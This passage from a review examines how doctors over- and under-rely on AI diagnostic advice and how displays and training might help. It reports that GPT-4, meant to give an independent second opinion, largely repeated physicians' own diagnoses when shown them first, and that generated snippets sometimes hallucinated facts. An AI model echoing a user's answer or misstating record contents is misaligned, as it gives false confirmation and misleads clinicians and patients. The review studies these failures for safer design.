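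However, the comparison group received good advice, so the difference may have arisen because the errors led physicians to abandon correct ideas, because these physicians lacked the help that the other group received, or both. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

The trial also does not measure the effect of training because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course. The physicians were clearly still vulnerable, but they might have done just as badly or much worse without it.

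### Earlier results without language models

Similar effects appeared before doctors used language models for diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US hospital clinicians vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with heat maps as explanations. Deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. With heat maps, the loss was 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

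In another 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. According to Sánchez, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

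These are some of the largest effects in the literature, and the study's design partly explains them. The readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, later suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's would be, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists assigned the wrong category more than half the time.

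A system can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British readers of breast screening images. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. A missing evidence snippet could plausibly have the same effect.

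### An assistant that listens to the consultation

In clinics, advice may arrive while the doctor is still questioning the patient. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a system that transcribes the conversation, displays possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and suggests questions and examinations. Its language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, draw on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. The company that makes the system is among the researchers' listed affiliations.

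Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with virtual patients played by a language model. The researchers randomized whether the physician could see the assistant's suggestions in each consultation. They had chosen difficult cases, and physicians could not look anything up in either condition. The correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. For the physician's first choice, the estimates were 57.0% and 47.8%, but the confidence interval included no difference. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

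The assistant also generated suggestions when the physician could not see them, so the researchers could count how often physicians independently made the same mistake as the assistant. The table shows how often the physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's leading suggestion.

| | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
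| Wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, physicians who could not see it still gave the same wrong diagnosis 40% of the time, so counting every match as over-reliance would greatly exaggerate the assistant's effect. Seeing the suggestion raised agreement by about 17 percentage points when it was wrong and 18 when it was correct. Physicians seem to have moved towards the suggested answer without getting better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, and accuracy improved because most suggestions were correct.

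This study's evidence for over-reliance is inconclusive. After adjustment, the difference for wrong suggestions was 17.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8. With 98 wrong suggestions, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

The benefit seemed to depend heavily on how hard the case was. The assistant raised top-three accuracy by about 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by about 8 points in the easiest quarter. Part of this pattern may be an artifact, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how badly physicians did without help in the same study. A case that went badly by chance would count as hard and then appear to benefit from the assistant. The same problem affects their finding that weaker physicians gained most, so they treat both results as ideas for further testing.

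### Experience, time pressure and difficulty of checking

Experience usually reduces over-reliance, but by very different amounts. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast cases. The residents read descriptions of the images instead of viewing them. Each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it, and each resident was shown either the correct or the wrong version at random. The residents then chose the next step, such as ordering a biopsy or returning the patient to annual screening.

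The table sets their accuracy beside that of the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

| Readers | Task | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, years 1–3 | Choose next step from a written report | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents, years 4–5 | Choose next step from a written report | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Categorize a mammogram | 79.7% | 19.8% |
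| Moderately experienced radiologists | Categorize a mammogram | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Categorize a mammogram | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The senior residents were hardly affected, while radiologists with much more experience did far worse on the mammograms. This may be because the residents could check the advice more easily. A written report lists the suspicious features, so a resident who has learned the rules can see that a low risk does not fit those features. Someone reading a mammogram must first find and interpret the features. But the mammogram readers also had an initial run of correct suggestions, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause.

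The junior residents did worst on cancers. They chose the right next step in 92% of cancer cases when the estimate was correct, but in only 48% when it was wrong. They partly noticed when the estimate was wrong, as their median confidence in it fell from 4 out of 5 to 3, while the senior residents' confidence fell from 5 to 1. Even when residents put a case in the correct BI-RADS group, they followed the wrong estimate in deciding what to do in 19.4% of such cases, according to Dusunceli Atman and colleagues.

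The study had no group without AI, so part of the junior residents' loss may be the absence of helpful advice. All the senior residents had also completed a rotation in breast radiology, so the results cannot separate general experience from specific knowledge. Specific knowledge seems more likely to matter, since a cardiologist with 20 years of practice may still struggle to catch an error about a rash.

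In the tumor-cell study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists with more experience also relied less on AI. Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates moved slightly less towards the AI's figure, but those who were more confident after seeing it had moved further. High confidence in an assisted answer may come partly from the AI, so it does not show that the doctor has checked the answer.

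In that study, time pressure from a ten-second countdown did not make wrong advice more likely to overturn a correct assessment. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumor cells for a common type of DNA sequencing. Participants gave the AI's figure more weight under time pressure, however (0.54 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1). When wrong advice overturned a correct assessment, the final estimate was off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to rule out that time pressure makes these errors more frequent, and a countdown is not much like a busy shift with interruptions.

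The pathologists' estimates were closer to the truth on average with AI. But at the 25% threshold, they corrected 29 wrong assessments after correct advice and changed 38 correct assessments to wrong ones after wrong advice. An assistant that slightly improves most estimates can still do harm if its errors move others across the threshold used to decide on treatment or testing.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in some kinds of work than in others because its output is easier to check. During a colonoscopy, software marks a possible polyp and the doctor can look at the marked spot. In one trial, this kind of software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Checking a diagnosis written by a language model, however, can take almost as much reasoning as making the diagnosis. No study in his review varied the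 effort of checking while keeping the task the same, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, evidence snippets should work best when they point to a specific fact in the record, and worst when the doctor has to accept a chain of inference.

### Ignoring correct advice

Doctors also reject advice that would have helped them. In the CORA study, physicians who were wrong at first rejected CORA's correct answer 61 times, while those who were right at first switched to its wrong answer 17 times. Under-reliance therefore led to more wrong answers than over-reliance did, and the physicians' final accuracy (82.6%) was lower than CORA's alone (87.5%).

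Researchers often cite a trial of GPT-4, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), as evidence of the same problem. In the trial, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult vignettes based on real patients. They had to list possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the next steps. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources.

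Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit is possible. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than physicians working without it, but the confidence interval runs from 2 to 30 points because the researchers ran the model only three times on the same six cases.

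The result could reflect either poor questions or rejected advice, because Goh and colleagues did not count how many correct suggestions appeared on the physicians' screens. The researchers had developed a careful prompt for the test of GPT-4 alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model at most once before. A physician who asks a narrow question may never receive the diagnosis that the full case description would have produced. CORA's physicians all saw the answer, so the 61 rejections are much better evidence of under-reliance.

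Assistance had more favorable results in later studies. In a 2025 trial by many of the same researchers, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, physicians with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it on decisions about managing patients, not just naming the disease. Top-three accuracy also improved with the consultation assistant in Madrid, which took in the conversation automatically, so physicians did not have to write a prompt. This is consistent with the idea that asking the right question was part of the difficulty in 2024, but the cases, models and comparison groups also differed.

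A single average across these studies would be hard to use. The effect of wrong advice depends on how often doctors would have made the same mistake anyway, which ranges from almost never to nearly half the time in the studies above. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of older decision support systems, which found that wrong advice raises the likelihood of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. That work predates language models and covers tasks as different as reading heart tracings and prescribing drugs. Sánchez's October 2026 review does not pool the newer results, because the harms it describes involve different mechanisms and study designs.

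### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

Fluent wording is one suspected cause of over-reliance, since confident prose may make a weak argument seem stronger. The X-ray experiment gives this some support, because written reasons led to more agreement with wrong suggestions than heat maps did. But the text also contained more specific information than the maps, which may explain the difference instead. Advice can also mislead without fluent prose, since a bare BI-RADS category badly misled radiologists in the mammogram experiment. Sánchez also cites a study in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A better test of fluency would give some doctors polished prose and others a plain list, with the same facts and diagnosis in both.

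Another explanation is that doctors treat a citation as a substitute for checking. Chanda and colleagues favor a version of this, arguing that a display meant to invite scrutiny can replace scrutiny. Their experiment doesn't test this well, because the doctors had to rate every passage. In 15 of the 17 cases in which doctors adopted a wrong answer, they had judged a passage supportive. They more likely checked and reached the wrong conclusion, perhaps because the passage covered the right disease without establishing the answer.

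Following the system may also be sensible. Suppose a doctor has a 70% chance of being right on a question, the system has an 87.5% chance, and their errors are independent. The chance that only the system is right is 0.875 × 0.30, or about 26%, and the chance that only the doctor is right is 0.70 × 0.125, or about 9%. When they disagree, the system is therefore three times as likely as the doctor to be right. For a doctor with a 95% chance of being right, the two figures are about 4% and 12%, so the doctor should usually keep their answer. The same holds whenever the doctor's chance of being right on that question exceeds the system's.

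The CORA results fit this reasoning in part. When either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first, it was CORA in 171 of 219 decisions (78%). Physicians who switched to CORA's answer every time would have gained 171 right answers and lost 48, a better balance than the physicians achieved. Some over-reliance is therefore to be expected when a system is usually right, and calling every such case a bias is unfair to doctors who had good reason to doubt themselves.

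But the physicians gave perceived citation support too much weight. CORA was right in 67% of these disagreements when no citation seemed supportive and in 84% when at least one did, while the share in which physicians adopted its answer rose from 25% to 75%. They were too skeptical of answers without apparent support, and they usually accepted wrong answers that seemed to have it.

Sensible deference also does not explain the mammogram results. After the first ten images, the suggestions were right 70% of the time, while the readers scored about 80% when the suggestion was correct. However, the readers had good reason to trust the system after ten correct suggestions, and they did not know it had become less reliable. Doctors are in a similar position when a vendor updates a model, or when they use it for patients unlike those in its validation study. An experiment could separate sensible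 deference from the effect of how the system presents its advice by telling some doctors how accurate the system is on the kind of case in front of them. If they were deferring sensibly, they should follow it less when that accuracy is low. If they followed it just as often, the presentation would be the more likely cause.

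## Designing the display

A developer can reduce over-reliance without changing the model, by changing what doctors see and when they see it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides the remedies into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help people judge how reliable the system is, through explanations or statements of how certain the model is. A clinical display can combine the two, but each takes time or screen space, and some remedies introduce errors of their own.

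### The original passage or a rewritten snippet

In the test by McInerney and colleagues, clinicians found the language model's snippets useful more often than raw sentences from the record, but the rewriting introduced some hallucinations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which generated explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

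A reasonable compromise is to use the rewritten snippet as a heading and print the original passage directly beneath it. A link to the passage would save space, but the doctor would have to decide which links to open, and a plausible hallucination gives no reason to check. With the passage visible, a doctor who reads "The patient has a history of heart failure" can see that the report mentions only a bypass operation. The passage should include a sentence or two on either side, plus the date and type of note. Showing the passage won't help when the record is out of date, or when an accurate passage is irrelevant to the present illness.

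The argument for this layout is based on where the errors occurred, not on a comparison of clinicians using the two layouts. A hospital could run that comparison by mixing known false snippets with true ones, printing the passage for half of the snippets and offering only a link for the rest, then counting how many false statements the doctors accept. Detecting a fall in the acceptance rate from 60% to 30% would take about 40 judgments of false snippets per layout, and more if each doctor judged several.

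### Evidence for and against several diagnoses

Most diagnostic systems give an answer and then the reasons for it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this "recommend and defend" and contrasts it with evaluative AI, an approach that Tim Miller proposed in 2023. In evaluative AI, the doctor picks a diagnosis to examine, and the system displays evidence for and against it. The doctor can then examine other diagnoses the same way and compare them. The system never recommends one, so the doctor has no single answer to accept or reject. Miller illustrated the idea with an interface for detecting skin cancer.

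This approach takes mental effort, and people may prefer a recommendation. Some clinicians do seem comfortable with it, though. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examined how clinicians worked with the AI Clinician, a tool that predicts the effects of different treatments. Those who found it most useful treated its output as additional evidence alongside their own assessment. This finding shows what they valued, but not whether they caught more of the tool's mistakes.

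A test of evaluative AI needs at least three groups. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compares a recommendation, an explanation without a recommendation, and evidence for and against each option. Its hypotheses are that the evidence display reduces over-reliance compared with the recommendation, and under-reliance compared with the explanation alone. Without the explanation-only group, researchers could not tell whether any benefit came from the opposing evidence or just from withholding the recommendation.

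Opposing evidence also takes extra work to produce. McInerney and colleagues' system writes a snippet only when a report points towards the condition, so a report of clear lungs would produce nothing against pulmonary edema. The developer has to add a question such as "Does this report contain a finding that makes pulmonary edema less likely?" This should be a separate yes/no question, because a combined prompt that requires counterevidence could lead the model to invent evidence, like the inventions Ahsan and colleagues found.

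A two-column layout can also mislead. If one strong finding supports edema and three weak ones count against it, a clinician who glances at the columns might think the evidence is mostly against. Ordering each column by the size of the log-odds contributions helps if the sizes are roughly right. McInerney and colleagues thought theirs looked inflated, so it might be better to label findings as strong or weak than to print the numbers.

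### How many snippets

Each additional snippet may tell the doctor something useful, but it may also be false. The table below roughly illustrates this trade-off, based on McInerney and colleagues' finding that 37.8% of snippets were useful and 12% of rewritten snippets were hallucinated. It assumes that every snippet is rewritten and that these rates apply to each one independently.

| Snippets displayed | Chance of at least one useful snippet | Chance of at least one hallucination |
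|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 12% |
| 3 | 76% | 32% |
| 5 | 91% | 47% |
| 10 | 99% | 72% |

Showing ten snippets instead of five raises the chance of seeing something useful by 8 percentage points and the chance of seeing something false by 25 points. The gain in useful information is probably even smaller in practice, because a good ranking puts the useful snippets first. It seems sensible to show three to five at first and the rest on request. The right number also depends on how harmful it would be to miss a finding, and a doctor looking for a rare cause may want to see them all.

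A doctor may mistake a short list of snippets for the whole record, so the display should state how many reports the system searched and how many snippets it left out.

### Warning that the advice may be wrong

Doctors need to doubt some answers more than others. A permanent notice that "AI can make mistakes" does not help them tell which, because it applies equally to every answer.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with training in AI to two groups. Both groups worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

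One group of physicians saw ChatGPT's recommendations alone. The other also saw a nudge, a cue meant to influence behavior without removing any options. The nudge combined a notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests with a numeric rating of each recommendation, shown with a red, orange or green light. The rating was the average from three language models made by different developers. Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning, and the group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

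According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers planned to show a red light when the three models' average rating was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests, orange when it was higher but under 100%, and green only when all three models gave a rating of 100%. If ChatGPT's test accuracy is 85%, ratings of 90, 80 and 70 average 80, so the light is red. Ratings of 95, 90 and 85 average 90, so it is orange. If a newer version of ChatGPT scores 92% on the tests, the same average of 90 turns the light red. A hospital that adopted these rules would have to recheck the colors after every model update.

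The trial had only two groups, so it cannot show which part of the nudge worked. The accuracy notice is the same for every case, so it may have made physicians more cautious about all the advice. The light could have directed that caution toward the incorrect recommendations. The distinction matters for cost because the notice needs one line of text, while the light needs three more model calls for every recommendation. A trial with four groups (neither part, notice only, light only, both) would separate the effects.

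The accuracy notice could also mislead if the tests behind it are easier than the hospital's cases. CORA, the dermatology system, did much better on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones from recent case reports, so a notice based on the multiple-choice score would make clinicians trust the system too much with unusual patients.

Doctors also need to know what the nudge does when the advice is correct, which cannot be determined from the 7.6-point gain alone. The registered aim was to improve scores on vignettes with flawed advice. If the gain covers only those three vignettes, the nudge could still have led physicians to reject correct advice on the other three. If the gain is an average over all six, it could reflect a gain of about 15 points with flawed advice and no change with correct advice, or a gain of about 18 points and a loss of 3. In their December 2025 protocol, Qazi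 and colleagues also planned to compare red with orange signals, which would help show whether physicians responded to the color.

### When the raters make the same mistake

The traffic light is useful only if the rating models detect errors. According to the registered plan, the three raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which also supplied the advice. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may make the same mistake and all rate a wrong answer highly.

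The planted errors probably made this problem look smaller than it is. The researchers created them by altering the recommendations, so the raters may well have been able to identify the correct answers. In ordinary use, errors come from gaps in the advising model's knowledge or from its misreadings, and other models are more likely to share these weaknesses. A developer should therefore test the light on a log of the product's real errors.

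Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the light turns red for 90 of the 900 correct ones. The table compares a light that catches most errors with one that misses most of them.

| Wrong answers that turn the light red | Answers with a red light | Share of red answers that are wrong | Share of other answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 170 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 40 of 100 | 130 | 31% | 6.9% |

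Doctors will probably be less careful with answers that don't carry a red light. These answers are wrong almost three times as often with the weaker light as with the better one, and nothing on the screen shows the difference. With either light, 90 correct answers are marked red, and doctors may reject some of them.

A warning must also make clear what it refers to. An automatic citation check can mark a snippet as supported by its source, but clinicians may read a green tick beside the snippet as approval of the diagnosis. The physicians in CORA accepted wrong answers far more often when a citation seemed to support them. "These words are in the note of 4 March" is safer than "verified" because it covers only what the software has checked.

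### Showing nothing

The system could withhold advice that is likely to be wrong and leave the decision to the doctor, an approach called selective prediction. Developers often estimate its benefit by simulation, assuming that doctors who receive no advice on a case will decide as if the system did not exist.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. They read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For each patient, they decided separately whether to treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) with steroids.

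Each clinician did three cases without AI and then six with it. The model, a conventional classifier and not a language model, gave each of the three diseases a score from 0 to 100. In three of the six cases, at least one score was misleading. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the software replaced only the misleading scores with the message "the model defers to you".

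The table gives the results for the predictions that the software had marked for withholding.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions displayed | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a disease the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a disease untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions and showing a message instead brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level, but did not reduce missed treatments. These were as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, and 11 percentage points more common than without AI.

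Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the disease was absent. The diseases with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily, making clinicians less likely to consider the others. Clearer wording alone may not solve this, because participants in this group had to confirm before continuing that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the disease was present. The response form also asked them about each disease separately.

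The statistical tests compared each version of the AI with no AI. Displaying wrong predictions clearly reduced accuracy, by 12 points. Withholding them left a 7-point gap that was not statistically significant. But no test compared withholding with displaying, so the 5-point difference between them is less certain than it looks in the table.

Prior experience with AI may have affected how clinicians responded when the software withheld predictions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had not used a decision support tool in practice, and by 2 points among the 78 who had. However, the experienced group was older and included fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The researchers treat the subgroup results as exploratory.

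A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. Their software withheld all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. In a clinic, a system has to rely on the model's uncertainty, so it will display errors that the model makes confidently. If it withheld half of the wrong predictions, the accuracy figures from this study imply that clinicians would be right in about 52.5% of all the cases with wrong predictions, only 2.5 points better than with no withholding. The clinicians would also lose any correct predictions that the system withheld by mistake.

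Whether to hide uncertain advice depends on which error does more harm. An unnecessary dose of a diuretic and an untreated pneumonia are not equally serious. Jabbour and colleagues consider undertreatment potentially the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure, so hiding uncertain advice is a poor default for these patients. A display of written evidence could instead withhold the conclusion and keep the passages. Doctors would still see a note about fever and cough but no estimate of the risk of pneumonia. This might stop them from mistaking missing advice for a negative result, but it needs testing.

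An empty space can also mean several things. The system may have searched the record and found nothing, failed to search some of the notes, or found evidence that was too uncertain to display. Doctors would reasonably respond differently to each, so the screen should show which applies.

### Letting the doctor answer first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms with lay participants, who had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it if they wanted it. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with simply displaying the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which is a problem for vendors whose products depend on good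 reviews.

More recent research suggests that physicians, too, are influenced by whether they see an AI's answer before forming their own. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions. The physicians' accuracy held up when the advice was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. But even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first, especially when a language model had written an explanation.

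A trial with a language model found a more mixed result for answering first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes that Goh and colleagues had used in 2024. A custom version of GPT-4 analyzed each case and then wrote a synthesis comparing its analysis with the physician's.

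In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could use the system from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians wrote answers using ordinary resources, pasted the case and those answers into the system, and then revised or kept their answers. Graders who did not know the source of an answer scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Average score |
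|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the AI-second group. That group's 6.8-point gain (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) therefore includes any corrections the physicians would have made on a second look without AI. The AI-first group's 9.9-point advantage (4.7 to 15.0) comes from comparing different physicians.

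The 3-point difference between the AI-first and AI-second groups could easily be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16), but this was one of several secondary comparisons and needs confirmation. Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory.

These results are compatible with the finding on deference. GPT-4 did better than the average physician on these vignettes, so deferring to it would usually raise the score. The trial included no planted errors, and it cannot show how often physicians in the AI-first group would have given up a right answer. In the AI-second group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians saw the AI's opinion, and fell in 12. Asking doctors for their answer before showing them the AI's matters most when they are likely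 to know something the system does not, or when the system's accuracy on such patients is unknown.

Cases also took longer when physicians gave their own answers before seeing the AI's. They averaged 688 seconds in this AI-second group and 631 seconds in the AI-first group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds. All six were in the AI-second group, where they made up 14% of participants, and some had pasted in the case without their own answers. If physicians skip this step in a supervised study, they will probably skip it on a busy ward unless the software requires it.

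### A second opinion that copies the first

In the AI-second order, the physician's answers also appeared to influence the model's. The researchers had told GPT-4 to analyze the case before considering the physician's answers, but the physicians pasted the case and their answers into the same message. In a sample of 29 AI-second cases, GPT-4's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the researchers compared the same physicians' diagnoses with 29 lists that GPT-4 had produced without seeing them, all three appeared in only 3% of the lists. For the recommended next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of cases when GPT-4 had seen the physician's answers and 24% when it had not.

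The sample covered only two of the six vignettes, but the difference is large (14 cases against 1). Agreement between the physician and the model was therefore weak confirmation, because the model was less likely to offer something different when the physician had left out the right diagnosis. Yet 97% of the AI-second group said that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes influence in both directions, so a physician who is on the right track may also improve the model's answer. That benefit matters less when the second opinion is meant to catch the physician's mistakes.

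A developer can remove this influence fairly easily by having the software send the model the record alone, save the reply, and only then send the physician's answer for comparison. This is more dependable than an instruction in the prompt, which did not work here, because the model cannot copy an answer it has not received. The record sent to the model must also exclude the physician's working diagnosis, which may already be in today's admission note.

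### What the synthesis adds

The synthesis listed each diagnosis, marked whether the physician, the model or both had proposed it, and gave brief evidence for and against it. The AI-second group saw the synthesis immediately after the model's analysis, while for the AI-first group it was optional. Of the displays in these studies, it is the closest to an evaluative display for physicians using a language model, although it appeared alongside the model's own ranked diagnoses.

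Nobody tested the synthesis separately, so its contribution is unknown. The scores for evidence for and against each diagnosis differed by only 0.37 points between the two groups, but this is weak evidence about the synthesis because both groups had access to it. In 10% of AI-second cases, the model did not display the synthesis. A developer can prevent this by building the table in ordinary software, having the model fill in the cells, and showing an error message if any are empty.

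Everett and colleagues credit the customized workflow for their physicians' gains, because physicians in the 2024 trial had barely improved with standard GPT-4. The two trials had similar scores for physicians without AI and for the AI alone. But 32% of the 2024 participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of Everett's. Everett's participants therefore had more experience with such tools, and they also didn't have to come up with a prompt. Either could explain part of the difference in gains.

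The system also made factual errors. It reported that one patient had a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, which is below the usual threshold. One participant noticed and corrected the error. Printing the temperature beside the word "fever" in the synthesis would have made the mistake easier for everyone to see.

### Redesigning one screen

The patient with atrial fibrillation shows how these choices fit together. The original screen showed the clinician a passage about an old heart tracing that ended by stating that the patient was at risk of pulmonary edema. The new version starts with an empty box, where the clinician enters one to three possible diagnoses. The software has already analyzed the record without access to them. Once the clinician has entered them, the following screen appears. Everything in it except the heart tracing is invented.

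| | Pulmonary edema | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Heart tracing, 4 March: atrial fibrillation with a rapid rate | Nursing note, 5 March: new cough |
| Evidence against | None found in 25 reports | Temperature normal, 3 to 5 March |
| Not found in the record | Chest X-ray report after 4 March | Chest X-ray report after 4 March |
| The system's inference | A rapid, irregular heartbeat can cause fluid to build up in the lungs | No estimate, because the findings conflict. Pneumonia remains possible |

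The display shows the original wording of each passage beneath its summary. The entry for the missing X-ray report may be the most useful, because the doctor can see from it what to check next. It is also risky, since the report may exist in a system that the software cannot search. The entry should therefore read "not found" and never "not done".

The reasons for the changes vary in how well the evidence supports them.

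| Change | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor answers first | Physicians defer more when they see the AI's answer first | Moderate for deference; Everett and colleagues found no clear benefit in overall scores |
| The model analyzes the record separately | It otherwise tends to repeat the doctor's diagnoses | Moderate: a large difference, but in 58 cases from two vignettes |
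| Original wording under each summary | The doctor can see when a summary is false | Indirect: based on the hallucinations that McInerney and colleagues found |
| Inference on its own line | The doctor can tell facts in the record from the model's reasoning | Indirect, and untested as a layout |
| Evidence for and against two diagnoses | A single recommendation invites the doctor to accept or reject it | Weak for clinicians: mainly theory, plus one trial that tested it as part of a package |
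| A few snippets, with the rest on request | More snippets mean more reading and more false statements | Weak: a calculation from a small study |
| A reason for doubt beside the affected diagnosis | A specific warning may direct attention to likely errors | Moderate for the nudge that Qazi and colleagues tested; weak for this wording |
| Passages remain when the system withholds its estimate | Doctors may take silence to mean that the disease is absent | Moderate for the problem, with 259 clinicians; untested as a solution |

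The new screen leaves out the traffic light. The nudge trial provides some support for including one, but a hospital should first test whether other models can detect its own system's errors. The screen also leaves out the risk that each snippet would imply by itself, because those figures can seem to contradict the overall estimate.

The blunt closing sentence about risk on the original screen may have helped persuade the clinician to take edema seriously, which the later report suggests was the right decision. If the redesign sets that sentence apart as an inference and places it beside evidence for another disease, a doctor might stay with "unlikely". A test of the redesign should therefore include both patients for whom the system is right and patients for whom it is wrong, and report RAIR and RSR separately. It should also record the time per case. If doctors find the screen too slow,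 the hospital could reserve the first-answer step for patients with an uncertain diagnosis and keep the original wording visible for everyone.

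## Training clinicians

A screen that prints the original passage under each summary still depends on the doctor to notice when the two disagree. A hospital can try to teach this and related skills. A course might cover:

- general knowledge of how language models fail, for example by inventing facts or agreeing with the user;
- how to check a snippet against its source;
- the typical errors of the hospital's own system, which doctors learn by working through cases with feedback;
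- a habit of answering before looking at the system's advice.

Courses often combine several of these, so a trial of a whole course cannot show which part helped.

### Better scores or better resistance

A course can raise average accuracy without making doctors better at spotting wrong advice. The table uses the earlier invented study of 200 decisions, in which doctors had a RAIR of 65% and an RSR of 40%. The last column shows twice as many exposures (cases where the doctor is right at first and the advice is wrong), as might happen with a weaker model.

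| Effect of the course | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy gain from the system | Gain with twice the exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 65% | 40% | 7 points | 1 point |
| Doctors follow more of all advice | 85% | 30% | 10 points | 3 points |
| Doctors recognize more wrong advice | 65% | 70% | 10 points | 7 points |
| Doctors distrust all advice | 40% | 80% | 6 points | 4 points |

The second and third rows have the same gain with the original system, so the two courses would look equal in a trial that reported only average scores. But doctors who had learned to recognize wrong advice would be much better protected if the system got worse.

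### Courses on how language models work

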